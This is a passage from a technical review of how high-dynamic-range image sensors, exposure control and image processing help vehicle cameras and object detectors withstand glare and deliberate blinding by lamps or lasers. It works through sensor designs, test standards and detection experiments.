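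Stray light obscures a dim object more than it obscures the stop sign, whose lettering and face differ by 1,000 electrons. Suppose a dim object produces 100 electrons more than its black background. In darkness, the total noise is 14.5 electrons, so the contrast-to-noise ratio is about 7. If stray light adds 10,000 electrons to both object and background, the noise rises to 101 electrons and the ratio falls to about 1, although the pixel is less than half full. The table compares this object with the stop sign.

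| Stray light per pixel (electrons) | Contrast-to-noise ratio, dim object | Contrast-to-noise ratio, stop sign | Ordinary sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 26 | Records both |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 9.3 | Records both |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 | Saturated |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Saturated |

The dim object is lost in noise before the ordinary sensor saturates, so extra range at the bright end does not protect it. The stop sign does benefit, because its lettering clips on the ordinary sensor once stray light passes about 24,000 electrons, while the HDR sensor keeps the signal-to-noise ratio above 1 up to about a million. The HDR sensor therefore tolerates about 41 times as much stray light for this sign, not 412 times. If the detector needs a ratio of 3, the factor falls to about 4.5. HDR thus protects high-contrast objects best, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night benefits much less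 than a reflective sign.

These ratios are for single pixels. A detector uses many pixels together, and averaging 49 of them would bring the dim object's ratio back to about 7. Averaging helps with a large, uniform object under an even veil, but it does little for thin lettering or a distant person who covers only a few pixels.

The ISP can also lose contrast that the sensor has recorded. With 10,000 electrons of stray light, the sign's lettering is only about 10 percent brighter than its face. The logarithmic curve described earlier would put the lettering and face fewer than two levels apart instead of 23, even though the contrast-to-noise ratio in the raw image is still 9.

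Stray light can make a conventional test result look better. The conventional signal-to-noise ratio counts all the light in a pixel as signal, so for the dim object it rises from 7 to about 100 when the veil appears, while the contrast-to-noise ratio falls from 7 to 1. When Koren placed a large light box behind his chart, the conventional ratio also improved in the darker patches, but the ratio for small differences within those patches got worse.

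### How engineers test vehicle cameras

Koren's remedy was a chart for measuring contrast directly. It has twenty large grey patches covering 95 decibels, and each contains two small patches, one twice as bright as the other. The tester divides the difference between the small patches by the noise in the large one. In many cases, people could barely see the difference when this contrast-to-noise ratio was between 3 and 10 decibels, or about 1.4 to 3.2. Koren left the equivalent threshold for machine vision to future work, and without it nobody can convert the ratio into a number of missed signs.

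The automotive industry has since adopted a similar approach. IEEE approved its current standard for automotive image quality, IEEE 2020-2024, in December 2024 and published it on 21 March 2025. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists the standard's seven performance indicators: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (how well a camera reproduces fine detail), flicker and contrast. The dynamic range indicator is based on the contrast-to-noise ratio, according to *IEEE-2020*, a guide from Image Engineering, a test-equipment maker whose engineers contributed to the standard. The indicator therefore depends on whether the camera can separate two brightness levels, which is closer to what a detector needs than the limits of a single pixel.

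Image Engineering names two contrast indicators. Contrast transfer accuracy describes how well a camera identifies and separates different contrasts, and contrast signal-to-noise ratio is the average measured contrast divided by its standard deviation. Contrast detection probability featured prominently while the standard was being drafted, but neither indicator has that name. Imatest named the measure as one of its two areas of work in the IEEE group, and *Automotive Image Quality Concepts for the next SAE levels* (Geese, 2020) linked it to HDR, low-light performance and how well a camera can detect an object.

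Contrast detection probability is the chance that a camera measures a contrast to within a set tolerance of its true value. Suppose the tolerance is 50 percent and contrast means the difference in electrons between an object and its background. In darkness, a measurement of the dim object's 100 electrons falls between 50 and 150 more than 99 percent of the time. With 10,000 electrons of stray light, it does so only about 27 percent of the time, because the light adds noise to the measurements of both object and background. If contrast instead means the ratio between the two brightness levels, stray light does more harm, since it pushes that ratio towards 1 even without noise. A probability is easier to use in a safety case than a figure in decibels, but it describes the image and not the detector's response to it.

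Laboratory results also depend on the chosen scene. Bowers recommends tests that represent difficult situations on real roads, such as tunnel exits, low sun and oncoming headlights at night. Mobileye's engineers also use recorded drives to estimate how much light reached each pixel, then simulate where the sensor would lose contrast. Bowers regards road tests as a way to find gaps in the laboratory plan, because they cover only part of a camera's operating range, and at random.

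Motion blur is one such gap. Bowers calculates that at 120 kilometres per hour, an 11-millisecond exposure blurs the image of a street sign by about 3 micrometres on the sensor at a distance of 50 metres, and by 7 micrometres at 30 metres. On a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels, the closer sign is blurred across more than two pixels. A test with a stationary chart would not show this blur, and the long exposure would even reduce the measured noise.

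IEEE's description of the published standard mentions neither a minimum dynamic range nor deliberate dazzling. A defender can use the standard's measures for flare, dynamic range and contrast, but has to choose a light source that represents an attack and decide what result is good enough. IEEE has authorised a further project under the same name, whose scope includes the effects of vehicle integration and dynamic system behaviour. Such tests could cover the windscreen in front of the lens and the reaction of automatic exposure, which a bench test of the camera alone can miss.

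## Ways to extend dynamic range and how each responds to a bright light

Most HDR sensors take two or more readings of a scene at different sensitivities and merge them into one image. Temporal HDR takes these readings in successive exposures, while single-exposure HDR takes them during the same interval. A few designs instead change how the pixel responds to light so that it no longer clips at a fixed level.

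A single scene is enough to compare these methods. In a pixel near the image of a lamp, stray light and light from the scene together produce 10,000 electrons per millisecond, and the pixel can hold 25,500 electrons. The pixel beside it shows an object 5 percent brighter than this background. A design helps against blinding if the raw image preserves that 5 percent difference.

### Exposures taken one after another

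Temporal HDR works with an ordinary pixel. The sensor takes a long exposure for the dark parts of the scene and one or more short ones for the bright parts. According to *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well in a 3.2 μm HDR*, this method needs only a partial frame memory to store rows between the long and short readouts, and adding even shorter exposures can extend the range. Earlier vehicle sensors read three or four exposures in succession, Bowers told AutoSens.

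If the camera uses exposures of 50, 6.25 and 0.8 milliseconds, the pixel near the lamp would collect 500,000 electrons in the longest and 62,500 in the middle one, so both exposures clip at 25,500. The shortest records 8,000 electrons for the background and 8,400 for the object. Photon noise and read noise together are about 90 electrons, so the difference of 400 is about 4.4 times the noise. An ordinary camera set to 0.8 milliseconds could record the object equally well, but the rest of the picture would be darker.

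To merge the exposures, the software divides each reading by its exposure time. This gives three estimates of the same quantity, electrons per millisecond, and the software takes their weighted average:

r = Σ wᵢ · (nᵢ / tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of electrons in exposure i, tᵢ the exposure time and wᵢ the weight. One sensible choice is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gives wᵢ = tᵢ² / (nᵢ + σ²), where σ is the read noise, and to set the weight of any clipped reading to zero. For a dim surface that produces 100 electrons per millisecond, the longest exposure then has about 90 percent of the weight, the middle one about 10 percent and the shortest less than 1 percent. Near the lamp, the shortest exposure has all of it.

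The software must give clipped readings zero weight because they underestimate the light. A clipped 50-millisecond exposure would give an estimate of only 510 electrons per millisecond. If the software averaged all three estimates equally, it would put the background at about 4,900 instead of 10,000, and the object would appear only 3.4 percent brighter than its surroundings.

The longest exposure is 62.5 times the shortest, so the merged image covers 104 decibels, 36 more than a single exposure, with all of the gain at the bright end. If diffraction spreads the light, the patch saturated by a steady lamp is about a quarter as wide in the merged image as in the 50-millisecond exposure.

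The signal-to-noise ratio drops abruptly where the software switches from one exposure to the next shorter one. Just below 510 electrons per millisecond, the longest exposure is almost full and has a ratio of about 160. Just above that level it clips, and the software has to use the middle exposure, which has collected about 3,200 electrons and has a ratio of about 55. A 5 percent difference in brightness therefore falls from 8 times the noise to less than 3 times. Stray light fades with distance from the lamp, so on a plain background these steps in noise form rings around it. Commonlands' *High Dynamic Range (HDR) in Computer Vision, Photography and Embedded Vision*, a lens supplier's guide, warns that such a step can cross a single object.

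Moving objects cause ghosting because each exposure records them in a different place. In the example, the midpoints of the longest and shortest exposures are about 32 milliseconds apart. A car crossing the road at 50 kilometres per hour moves 44 centimetres in that time, so its headlamps, taken from the shortest exposure, no longer line up with its dark bodywork, taken from the longest. Vehicle cameras need shorter exposures than these because a 57-millisecond sequence allows only about 17 images per second. Shorter exposures reduce the displacement but do not remove it.

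LED lamps can cause problems even when nothing moves. Many control their brightness by switching on and off faster than people can notice, and Bowers puts the lowest frequency to expect on the road at about 90 cycles per second. Suppose a traffic light at that frequency is on for a tenth of each cycle. An exposure of 0.8 milliseconds overlaps the lit part in only about 17 percent of frames. The longest exposure always includes several flashes, but if the lamp is bright enough to clip it, the merged image relies on a short exposure in which the lamp usually looks dark. A working red light can then disappear from most frames. Domeke and colleagues use a pulsed lamp to create the same mismatch between exposures deliberately.

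Some sensors give alternate rows different exposures instead of capturing full images one after another. This reduces vertical detail, and Commonlands describes jagged horizontal edges and row patterns under flickering light.

### Large and small photodiodes in one pixel

A split-pixel, or sub-pixel, sensor has two light-sensitive elements in each pixel. The large photodiode collects most of the light and records dark areas, while the small one collects much less and can still measure light where the large one has saturated. Both are exposed at the same time, so a moving car or flashing lamp cannot change between the two readings.

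*Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a design from Samsung. For the same light, the large photodiode produces ten times as much signal as the small one, and each can hold 10,000 electrons. The small photodiode can therefore measure light 10 times brighter before it fills, which adds 20 decibels of dynamic range at the bright end. It also has a storage capacitor that holds another 210,000 electrons, so in total it can measure light at least 210 times brighter than the large photodiode can.

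In the lamp scene, an 11-millisecond exposure would produce 110,000 electrons in the large photodiode, far more than it can hold. The small photodiode collects 11,000, and the brighter object adds 550 to that, about 5 times the photon noise of 105. This is slightly better than the three-exposure camera's result, and there is no ghosting between exposures.

*ISETHDR* (2024), a paper on synthetic driving scenes, simulated a sensor that takes three captures and follows a split-pixel design from OmniVision. Lens flare saturated the large photodiode over wide regions, but the small one preserved enough contrast to make a motorcyclist easier to see in the combined image. A deer in a dark area also remained visible. This supports the idea that split pixels can preserve detail under flare, but the simulation did not measure how many objects a detector would miss.

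### Two gains and an overflow capacitor

Conversion gain is the voltage each electron produces in the readout circuit. With dual conversion gain, the sensor reads the charge from one exposure twice, at high gain for dim light and at low gain for bright light. In Yoo and colleagues' sensor, a signal of 0.88 volts corresponds to about 4,800 electrons at the highest gain and 210,000 at the lowest.

Dual conversion gain lowers read noise but doesn't change the size of the photodiode, so a lamp saturates the pixel at the same light level with or without it. It gives much protection against blinding only when combined with extra storage, a less sensitive photodiode or a shorter exposure.

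A lateral overflow integration capacitor (LOFIC) gives each pixel extra storage. When the photodiode fills up, further electrons flow over a low barrier into the capacitor instead of being lost, and the sensor later reads both. According to Yoo and colleagues, a 2021 single-photodiode LOFIC pixel of the same size could store 600,000 electrons. In the lamp scene, it would keep all 110,000 electrons from an 11-millisecond exposure. The object would add 5,500 electrons, about 17 times the photon noise, compared with 5 times for the split pixel.

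Split pixels withstand brighter light than single-photodiode designs. In an 11-millisecond exposure, the single-photodiode design fills at about 55,000 electrons per millisecond, whereas Yoo and colleagues' small photodiode and capacitor fill only when the light is bright enough for the large photodiode to produce more than 190,000. An overflow capacitor on a fully sensitive photodiode retains more faint contrast under moderate stray light, but a less sensitive photodiode keeps working closer to the lamp. Laser Focus World's *Seeing is believing with today's CMOS image sensor technology* credits split-diode LOFIC sensors with the widest range for suppressing LED flicker and single-photodiode ones with a good balance between low-light quality and dynamic range.

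Yoo and colleagues' sensor has a dynamic range of 120 decibels. At equal exposure and light sensitivity, it tolerates about 82 times as much light as the example pixel, compared with the 412 times calculated earlier for an idealised 120-decibel sensor. The figure is lower because much of the sensor's extra range comes from its low read noise of 0.83 electrons, which improves detection of dim light without raising the saturation point.

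These designs also have noise steps, even though their readings come from the same exposure. In Yoo and colleagues' sensor, the signal-to-noise ratio falls at three handovers and reaches a minimum of 25 decibels, or about 18 to 1, with the chip at 105 °C. At that ratio, a 5 percent difference in brightness is slightly smaller than the noise in one pixel. In the lamp scene, the small photodiode has just begun to overflow into its capacitor. The estimated ratio at that point is about 30 decibels on a hot chip, so the difference in brightness between the object and its background would be only 1.6 times the noise, not 5 times. Much of this loss comes from leakage current, which increases exponentially with temperature, so a test of a cool camera may overestimate the performance of one behind a sunlit windscreen.

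*Real-time Tone Mapping* (2020), a survey of tone-mapping methods, notes another drawback of overflow pixels, which is that manufacturing variations in the barrier can make neighbouring pixels saturate at different levels. Later designs hold considerably more charge. F4News' *IEDM Image Sensors Session Dec 10 (today!)* (2025) lists abstracts from a semiconductor conference, including one for an automotive sensor with a single-exposure range of 129 decibels. Another sensor in the same session stores over 8.6 million electrons per pixel and reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 67.5 decibels, enough at its best to distinguish a brightness difference of 0.1 percent. Its pixels cover about seven times the area of the automotive sensor's, so far fewer would fit in the same chip area.

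LOFIC pixels can expose for a full LED cycle without saturating, but the 11 milliseconds this takes will blur nearby signs, as Bowers calculated. Rolling-shutter stripes are still possible, even though the readings within each pixel agree.

### What current vehicle sensors combine

Geurts, a research director at OmniVision, says the major suppliers of automotive sensors have adopted LOFIC pixels. Many products combine them with other methods, and manufacturers' ratings do not always show how much of the dynamic range comes from a single exposure.

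OmniVision has two sensors on NVIDIA's platform for autonomous vehicles. According to OMNIVISION (2026), the 8-megapixel OX08D10 for exterior cameras combines LOFIC with the company's own dual-conversion-gain technology. The 3-megapixel OX03H10 for parking cameras has split pixels, and the company claims this sensor covers 140 decibels in a single exposure.

*AR0823AT Hyperlux*, a product overview from the manufacturer onsemi, lists a range of up to 150 decibels with reduced LED flicker for the AR0823AT sensor. Shukri, in *Automotive Image Sensor Highlights*, reports from onsemi's presentation at a 2022 conference that about 110 decibels come from a long exposure with an overflow capacitor and the remaining 40 from a second, shorter exposure. The sensor is therefore partly a temporal HDR design. A steady lamp poses no special problem for the second exposure, but a changing lamp or a moving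 object may look different in it. A Sony design presented at the same event was similar, reaching about 108 decibels from simultaneous readings and about 130 with a short second exposure.

Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) rates its newer IMX828 at 120 decibels with LED flicker mitigation and 150 when the sensor is set to prioritise dynamic range. The difference suggests that the sensor handles flickering light less well when it reaches the higher figure. Sony says the sensor saturates at a luminance, or surface brightness, of 47,000 candelas per square metre. White paper in full sunlight reaches roughly 30,000, so the sensor can record sunlit surfaces. According to Sony, it can also record the colour of red LED tail lights. The sun's disc, at more than a billion candelas per square metre, is far beyond its limit.

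A wide range can also reduce the harm from automatic exposure. According to onsemi, the AR0823AT covers its 150 decibels without adjusting exposure. If a vehicle camera uses the sensor that way, a roadside lamp will not darken the rest of the picture as it would on an ordinary sensor, though it will still saturate a patch of the picture and add noise from stray light.

Sony and OmniVision have both worked with Mobileye on reducing motion blur. Sony's new mode continuously captures two HDR images with different exposure conditions. OmniVision's OX08D20 also has a new capture scheme, intended to reduce blur in nearby objects and improve pictures in low light. The company planned to start mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026 (OMNIVISION, 2025). Neither company gives results for a camera under deliberate blinding.

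Manufacturers disagree about which pixel design is best, though the two compared here were presenting their own products. According to Shukri, onsemi claims that its single photodiode gives less noise and sharper images than split pixels in certain combinations of light and temperature, while Sony considers its more complicated split-pixel design the best overall compromise. Saturation level, noise at the handovers and the share of range captured in one exposure are more useful to a defender than the highest decibel figure.

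### Pixels that do not clip in the ordinary way

A logarithmic pixel's output is proportional to the logarithm of the light. Each tenfold increase in brightness adds the same voltage, so six such increases, or 120 decibels, can fit into the normal output range. If 12 bits cover that range, a 5 percent difference in brightness spans about 14 levels whether the background is dim or bright. Under a steady lamp, the image fades gradually instead of abruptly turning white.

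Small differences between pixels can be as large as the steps that represent faint contrast, so the software has to correct them before it can recover accurate colours. According to *Real-time Tone Mapping*, the non-linear response can cause severe problems in reconstructing an image. The classic logarithmic pixel also measures the light at the moment of readout instead of collecting it over an exposure. This avoids much of the motion blur in good light, but the pixel can miss an LED between flashes and responds slowly in the dark.

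Each pixel in a modulo sensor starts again from zero when it passes its limit. Software must then work out how many times each pixel has wrapped round. For example, if pixels count from 0 to 255, brightness values of 250 and 260 in neighbouring pixels are recorded as 250 and 4. The recorded difference is −246, but adding one full range of 256 gives the correct difference of 10.

A modulo camera can recover true brightness only if that brightness changes by less than half the pixel's range between neighbouring pixels, according to *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025). In the lamp scene, a modulo pixel with a range of 25,500 electrons and an exposure of 6.25 milliseconds wraps twice. It records the background as 11,500 electrons and the object as 14,625. The difference of 3,125 electrons is correct and is about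 12 times the photon noise, compared with 4.4 times for the three-exposure camera.

The method fails at an exposure of 50 milliseconds. The background wraps 19 times and leaves 15,500 electrons, while the object wraps 20 times and leaves 15,000. The true difference is 25,000 electrons, almost the pixel's full range, but the software reconstructs −500, so an object brighter than its background appears slightly darker. A 5 percent step between neighbours breaks the condition once the background exceeds 255,000 electrons, ten times the pixel's range. The edge of a lamp will often break it at a lower level.

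Contreras and colleagues tested the modulo camera only in simulation, with no lamp in the scene. They brightened ordinary road photographs by factors of 1.5 to 4, then wrapped or clipped them, and detectors generally did better on the wrapped images. A factor of 4 is only 12 decibels, and the photographs had already lost any detail that the original camera clipped. Recovering each image took about 5 milliseconds on average, which is short enough for a vehicle camera.

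Photon-counting sensors register individual photons as electrical pulses and add them up, so they have almost no read noise. After each detection, the pixel is briefly unable to register another. In a simple model, the measured rate is

m = r / (1 + r · τ)

where r is the rate that a pixel without this dead time would count and τ the dead time. The lamp scene's 10,000 electrons per millisecond correspond to 10 million counts per second. With a dead time of 100 nanoseconds, the pixel registers only half of them, and the 5 percent difference shrinks to 2.4 percent. A steady light therefore compresses contrast before it removes it, although the counter itself can still overflow. Short flashes can cause larger errors, because the pixel misses more photons at the peaks and the average count no longer gives the average brightness.

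Each pixel in an event sensor compares the logarithm of the current light with an earlier value and sends a signal only when the change passes a threshold, so the sensor does not record complete images. A steady lamp produces a burst of signals when it appears and few afterwards, as long as nothing moves. A flashing lamp produces signals continuously, and these may crowd out signals from the scene. Event sensors detect moving edges well, but stray light reduces the edges' relative contrast. With 10,000 electrons of stray light, for example, the stop sign's lettering is about 10 percent brighter than its red face, and a pixel with a threshold of 15 percent would not register the edge between them. None of the vehicle sensors described above uses photon counting or event detection.

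### What tone mapping can discard

The merged image usually has more brightness levels than the rest of the system can handle. The three-exposure example covers 104 decibels, a ratio of about 150,000 to 1. If the ISP compresses this range into eight bits with a simple logarithmic curve, each level represents a brightness step of about 4.8 percent. The object beside the lamp then differs from its background by only about one level, although the difference was 4.4 times the noise in the raw data. With 12 bits, the same curve would separate them by about 17 levels.

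Tone mapping can also add errors. Domeke and colleagues mention halos and posterization, in which smooth changes in brightness turn into visible bands. Bowers warns that merging and tone mapping can remove details even when the picture looks well exposed.

Many cameras also use companding, which packs a wide range into fewer bits before sending it on. Companding can preserve useful range, as Commonlands notes, but it cannot restore a reading that clipped in the pixel. A defender therefore has to compare the merged raw data with the image that reaches the detector to find where an object disappeared. One remedy is to process images separately for the detector and the driver's display. Shukri reports that Sony proposed a three-chip stack in 2022, with the sensor on one chip and a separate ISP for each purpose on the other two.

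### The designs compared

| Design | Steady bright light | Changing light | Moving objects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal HDR | Shortest exposure sets the limit; noise jumps at handovers | Exposures can disagree; LEDs may look dark | Ghosting, plus blur in long exposures | Ordinary pixels, but extra memory and readout time |
| Split pixel | Small photodiode works after the large one saturates | Readings cover the same interval | No ghosting between readings; long exposures blur | Two photodiodes share the pixel area |
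| Dual conversion gain | Little extra protection by itself | Both readings use the same charge | Same blur as an ordinary exposure | Extra circuitry and a second readout |
| Overflow capacitor (LOFIC) | Stores extra charge and preserves faint contrast until full | Long exposures average LED flicker | No ghosting; long exposures blur | Capacitor area and noise at high temperature |
| Logarithmic response | Compresses bright areas instead of clipping abruptly | Can miss an LED between flashes | Little blur in good light, lag in the dark | Correction of differences between pixels |
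| Modulo sensor | Recovers detail if neighbouring pixels differ by less than half the range | Averages flicker within the exposure | Same blur as an ordinary exposure | Special pixels and software to undo the wrapping |
| Photon counting | Dead time compresses contrast; counters can overflow | Short flashes distort the count | Depends on the counting time | Detection and counting circuits for each pixel |
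| Event sensor | Few signals from a static scene; stray light hides weak edges | Flashing can flood the output | Records moving edges with little blur | Detectors designed for events instead of images |

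## Tests of object detection with and without high dynamic range

The most direct evidence for HDR as a defence comes from a small experiment with a stop sign and a laser, which Kühr and colleagues ran to demonstrate what their Raspberry Pi test camera could do. The other evidence concerns overexposed road photographs, tunnels and ordinary traffic, where nobody was trying to blind the camera.

### A stop sign above a laser

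The test camera cost about 70 dollars. It had a small Sony sensor with an HDR mode and a wide-angle lens covering 102 degrees. Kühr and colleagues placed a real stop sign 10 metres away and a commercial laser rangefinder directly below it, pointing at the camera. They compared three pictures: one without the laser, one with the laser on and HDR off, and one with both on. A general-purpose detector from the R-CNN family, which picks out candidate regions of an image and then classifies each one, gave these scores:

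| Object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | Missed | 0.9895 |
| Reference stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building labelled as a train | Not reported | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

With HDR on, the detector found the stop sign that it had missed with HDR off. The scores for a second stop sign in the same picture, used as a reference, hardly changed, so the laser had blinded only part of the frame. Stray light from a brighter source would probably have affected the second sign too.

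HDR did not remove the false train detection. The detector reported a train only when the laser was on, and switching on HDR lowered the detection's score by just 0.025. Any threshold low enough to be practical would still accept it. If the test had counted only missed signs, HDR would have appeared completely successful, even though the vehicle's software would still have received a false report of a train.

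The score of 0.9895 also does not show how much stronger the laser could have been before the detector missed the sign. Detector scores cluster near 1, and this detector gave a wrong label a score of 0.9923. It might still have detected the sign under a laser ten times as strong, or it might have missed it after a slight increase. Finding that limit would require tests at several light levels.

To explain the result, Kühr and colleagues subtracted the HDR picture from the ordinary one in the area around the sign and plotted the differences for each colour. Many red values were identical because the laser had saturated those pixels in both pictures. Where they differed, the most common difference was about 25 levels out of 256, with the ordinary picture redder. Green and blue were stronger in the HDR picture. HDR also shrank the saturated area, substantially in green and blue but less in red.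 Kühr and colleagues suggest that the detector found the sign because HDR separated the colours more clearly.

That explanation fits how a stop sign reflects light. Its white lettering and red face both reflect red, so they differ mostly in green and blue, the two colours in which HDR helped most. But the comparison used pictures whose colour and brightness the ISP had already adjusted. A simpler explanation is that a smaller white patch left more of the sign's outline visible. Kühr and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately, for example by changing only the colours in the ordinary picture and running the detector again. Either way, a white lamp would affect the three colours differently from this laser, so the result may not hold for other light sources.

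### How much one experiment can show

A full comparison needs four pictures: HDR on and HDR off, each with and without the laser. The experiment lacks one of the two pictures without the laser, so it cannot separate HDR's effect under attack from its effect on the same scene in ordinary light.

Switching on HDR also reduced the resolution of the camera's processed pictures from 4,608 by 2,592 pixels to 2,304 by 1,296, a quarter as many pixels. Many detectors rescale their input, which would reduce this difference, but combining or discarding pixels can still alter noise and fine detail. The ISP may matter more than the resolution. Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019), in *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*, call its configuration the key factor in controlling image quality for computer vision. If the ISP treats HDR pictures differently, some of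 the benefit may come from processing and not from the sensor.

Kühr and colleagues report no repeated trials. By the usual statistical standard, one success is compatible with any true detection rate above 5 percent, and one failure with any rate below 95 percent. More pictures of the same motionless scene would probably give similar results, so the larger uncertainty is about other scenes. The experiment used one light source, one detector and a hobbyist camera whose HDR mode may behave quite differently from the overflow and split-pixel sensors in current vehicles. It did not test an adaptive attacker, who would change the light in response to HDR.

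The abstract of a later version of the survey describes a larger review, of 92 papers instead of 77, and an online tool for assessing risk, but no further blinding results. The experiment shows that an HDR mode can let a detector find a sign despite a laser in at least one case, but not how often this happens.

### Detection on clipped and modulo images

Contreras and colleagues used more images and more detectors in their simulation of a modulo camera. They took 100 test images from KITTI, a standard collection of 7,481 urban driving photographs with labelled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They made four versions of each: clipped, as an ordinary sensor would record it after brightening; wrapped, as a modulo sensor would record it; recovered from the wrapped version by software; and the unclipped original, which they call ideal HDR. They then ran six sizes of the YOLOv10 detector on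 the images without retraining.

One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall R (the share of real objects that the detector reports):

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The table gives this score in percent for the strongest brightening, a factor of four. At that level, everything brighter than a quarter of the original maximum turns white in the clipped image.

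| YOLOv10 model | Clipped | Wrapped | Recovered | Unclipped original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n (smallest) | 35.2 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| s | 16.6 | 31.1 | 35.1 | 42.1 |
| m | 40.5 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 45.9 |
| b | 41.8 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 51.2 |
| l | 24.8 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| x (largest) | 27.1 | 43.9 | 48.1 | 62.3 |

Averaged over the six models, clipping cut the score from 50 to 31. The recovered images raised it to about 43, regaining about 60 percent of the loss. The gain over clipped images varied widely between models, with only 2.6 points for model m and 21 for model x.

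The largest model did best on the original images but scored lower than the smallest on clipped ones. A detector's accuracy on good images is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on clipped ones, and the benefit of HDR measured with one detector may not apply to another. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because neighbouring sizes of the same network family behave very differently for no obvious reason, and with 100 images a few difficult scenes could change the scores noticeably.

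The predicted boxes were also less accurately placed on clipped images. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. For the largest model at the strongest brightening, it was 48.8 percent on clipped images, 67.9 percent on recovered ones and 72.9 percent on the originals. A vehicle that uses a box's size or lower edge to estimate distance would do so less accurately, even when the detector had found the object.

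*Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) reports a similar result with a different recovery method, tested on KITTI with the largest YOLOv10 model. At a brightening factor of three, the hardest level in that test, the detector did better on the imperfectly recovered images than on either clipped or raw modulo images.

Contreras and colleagues also argue that modulo imaging is faster than HDR. The largest detector took about 79 milliseconds, including capture, on a recovered image and 136 on an HDR image. Most of that difference comes from their assumption that HDR needs three successive 33-millisecond captures. Single-exposure HDR sensors avoid most of this delay, so the comparison is of little use for judging them.

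The results are good evidence that clipping harms detectors and that undoing it helps. They do not measure how much a real HDR sensor would improve detection of objects beside a lamp, where stray light also matters.

### Better exposure and better processing

An ordinary sensor with better-chosen exposure might provide some of the benefit that people attribute to HDR. In *Neural Auto Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained an exposure-control network jointly with an image signal processor (ISP) and an object detector, so that all three learned from detection errors. For training, they recorded a set of HDR driving images and simulated what an ordinary sensor would capture from each at a given exposure. Rounding to whole numbers in the simulated sensor would normally block the gradients needed for training, so they computed the gradients as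 if rounding left the values unchanged.

Their exposure control improved mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over different levels of recall and then over the object classes, by more than 5 points over conventional methods. They also drove through Munich with two identical ordinary cameras side by side on the windscreen. The average brightness of the image determined one camera's exposure, and the network set the other's. Near the end of a tunnel, the network balanced the exposure between objects in the dark and brightly lit ones outside, and it adapted to the change of light as the car left the tunnel.

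A control of this kind could also help against a lamp. Suppose a conventional control keeps the picture's average level at 100 out of 255, and a lamp turns a fifth of the picture white. If the white patch shrinks as exposure falls, in the way diffraction predicts, the control will settle at about 71 percent of the original exposure, and the rest of the picture will lose about 29 percent of its signal. A network that had learned to give the sign more weight than the white patch might leave the exposure unchanged.

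Onzon and colleagues did not test that situation. Their 5-point gain compares two ways of controlling an ordinary sensor, so it does not show how either compares with an HDR sensor. Exposure control also cannot recover a sign if every exposure that captures enough signal leaves too much stray light over the sign. An attacker who knows about the network might find lights that mislead it, and tests in normal traffic would not reveal this.

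Processing can make a comparable difference with the same sensor. Robidoux, García Capel and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end High Dynamic Range Camera Pipeline Optimization*, automatically tuned the settings of automotive HDR sensors and ISPs for object detection. Mean average precision and mean average recall both improved by 33 percent over expert tuning and by 22 percent over the best method published at the time. They checked the results in a laboratory, using moving HDR scenes, and on the road. They also trained the detector on images with simulated merging errors so that it would tolerate the seams where an HDR camera switches between exposures.

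These tuning effects are so large that a badly tuned HDR camera could perform worse than a well-tuned ordinary one, so a test's result could depend on who prepared the cameras. Robidoux and colleagues note that they optimised only single frames and tried only a sparse selection of sensor settings. Their work therefore doesn't cover a sequence in which a lamp comes on and the camera adapts over several frames.

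Another approach is to keep the exposures separate instead of merging them. *Robust and Accurate Object Velocity Detection by Stereo Camera for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a pair of cameras that use a long exposure for objects and lanes and a short one for lights and traffic signs. According to the paper, the cameras must cover a brightness range of a factor of 1,000 at night, and compressing that range into one picture loses information. The system estimates depth from each exposure and combines only the depth maps. In a high-contrast scene, the result was denser than a depth map made from merged HDR pictures. Separate exposures could also prevent a poor tone-mapping curve from reducing the contrast of a sign beside a lamp in the short exposure, though the detector would have to run on more than one image.

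### What natural glare has in common with an attack

The low sun and a laser clip pixels in the same way. The clipped patch loses the same information in both cases, and a sensor with a higher saturation level makes the patch smaller. Badly chosen exposure and tone mapping also harm a detector in the same way under either light source. The studies of clipping, exposure and tuning therefore support the mechanism of the defence.

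The size of the benefit in natural glare is harder to apply to attacks. An attacker can put the light close to an important object, while natural glare falls there only by chance. Published scores average over all the objects in a set of images, and most of those objects are nowhere near the glare. If 5 percent of objects lie beside a strong light, and HDR raises the detection rate for those from 20 to 80 percent, the overall rate rises by only 3 percentage points. A modest average gain may therefore hide a large benefit for the objects that an attacker would choose. The average could also rise because exposure is generally better, without any benefit for those objects.

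The brightening in the modulo tests was also far weaker than the light at the centre of even a small laser's spot. Detectors' training images probably include many sunlit roads but few intense patches of a single colour.

The method used to merge exposures is another source of doubt. According to *UltraFusion* (2025), ordinary exposure fusion handles differences of 3 or 4 stops (factors of 8 to 16) but often fails beyond that because the images do not align or the lighting differs between them. The paper's own method merges exposures 9 stops apart (a factor of 512) by using a generative model to fill in the overexposed areas, guided by the darker image. The guidance is deliberately loose so that the model can produce a natural-looking picture when the two images don't match. This is useful in photography, but in a vehicle it could add convincing detail that no pixel recorded, and a higher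 detection score would then be weak evidence that the camera had captured the object.

### An experiment that would measure the benefit

A decisive test would find out how much more light an attacker needs to defeat a camera with HDR than one without it. At each of several light levels, the testers would record how often the detector finds a given object. They could then fit a curve such as

p(E) = p₀ / (1 + (E / E₅₀)^k)

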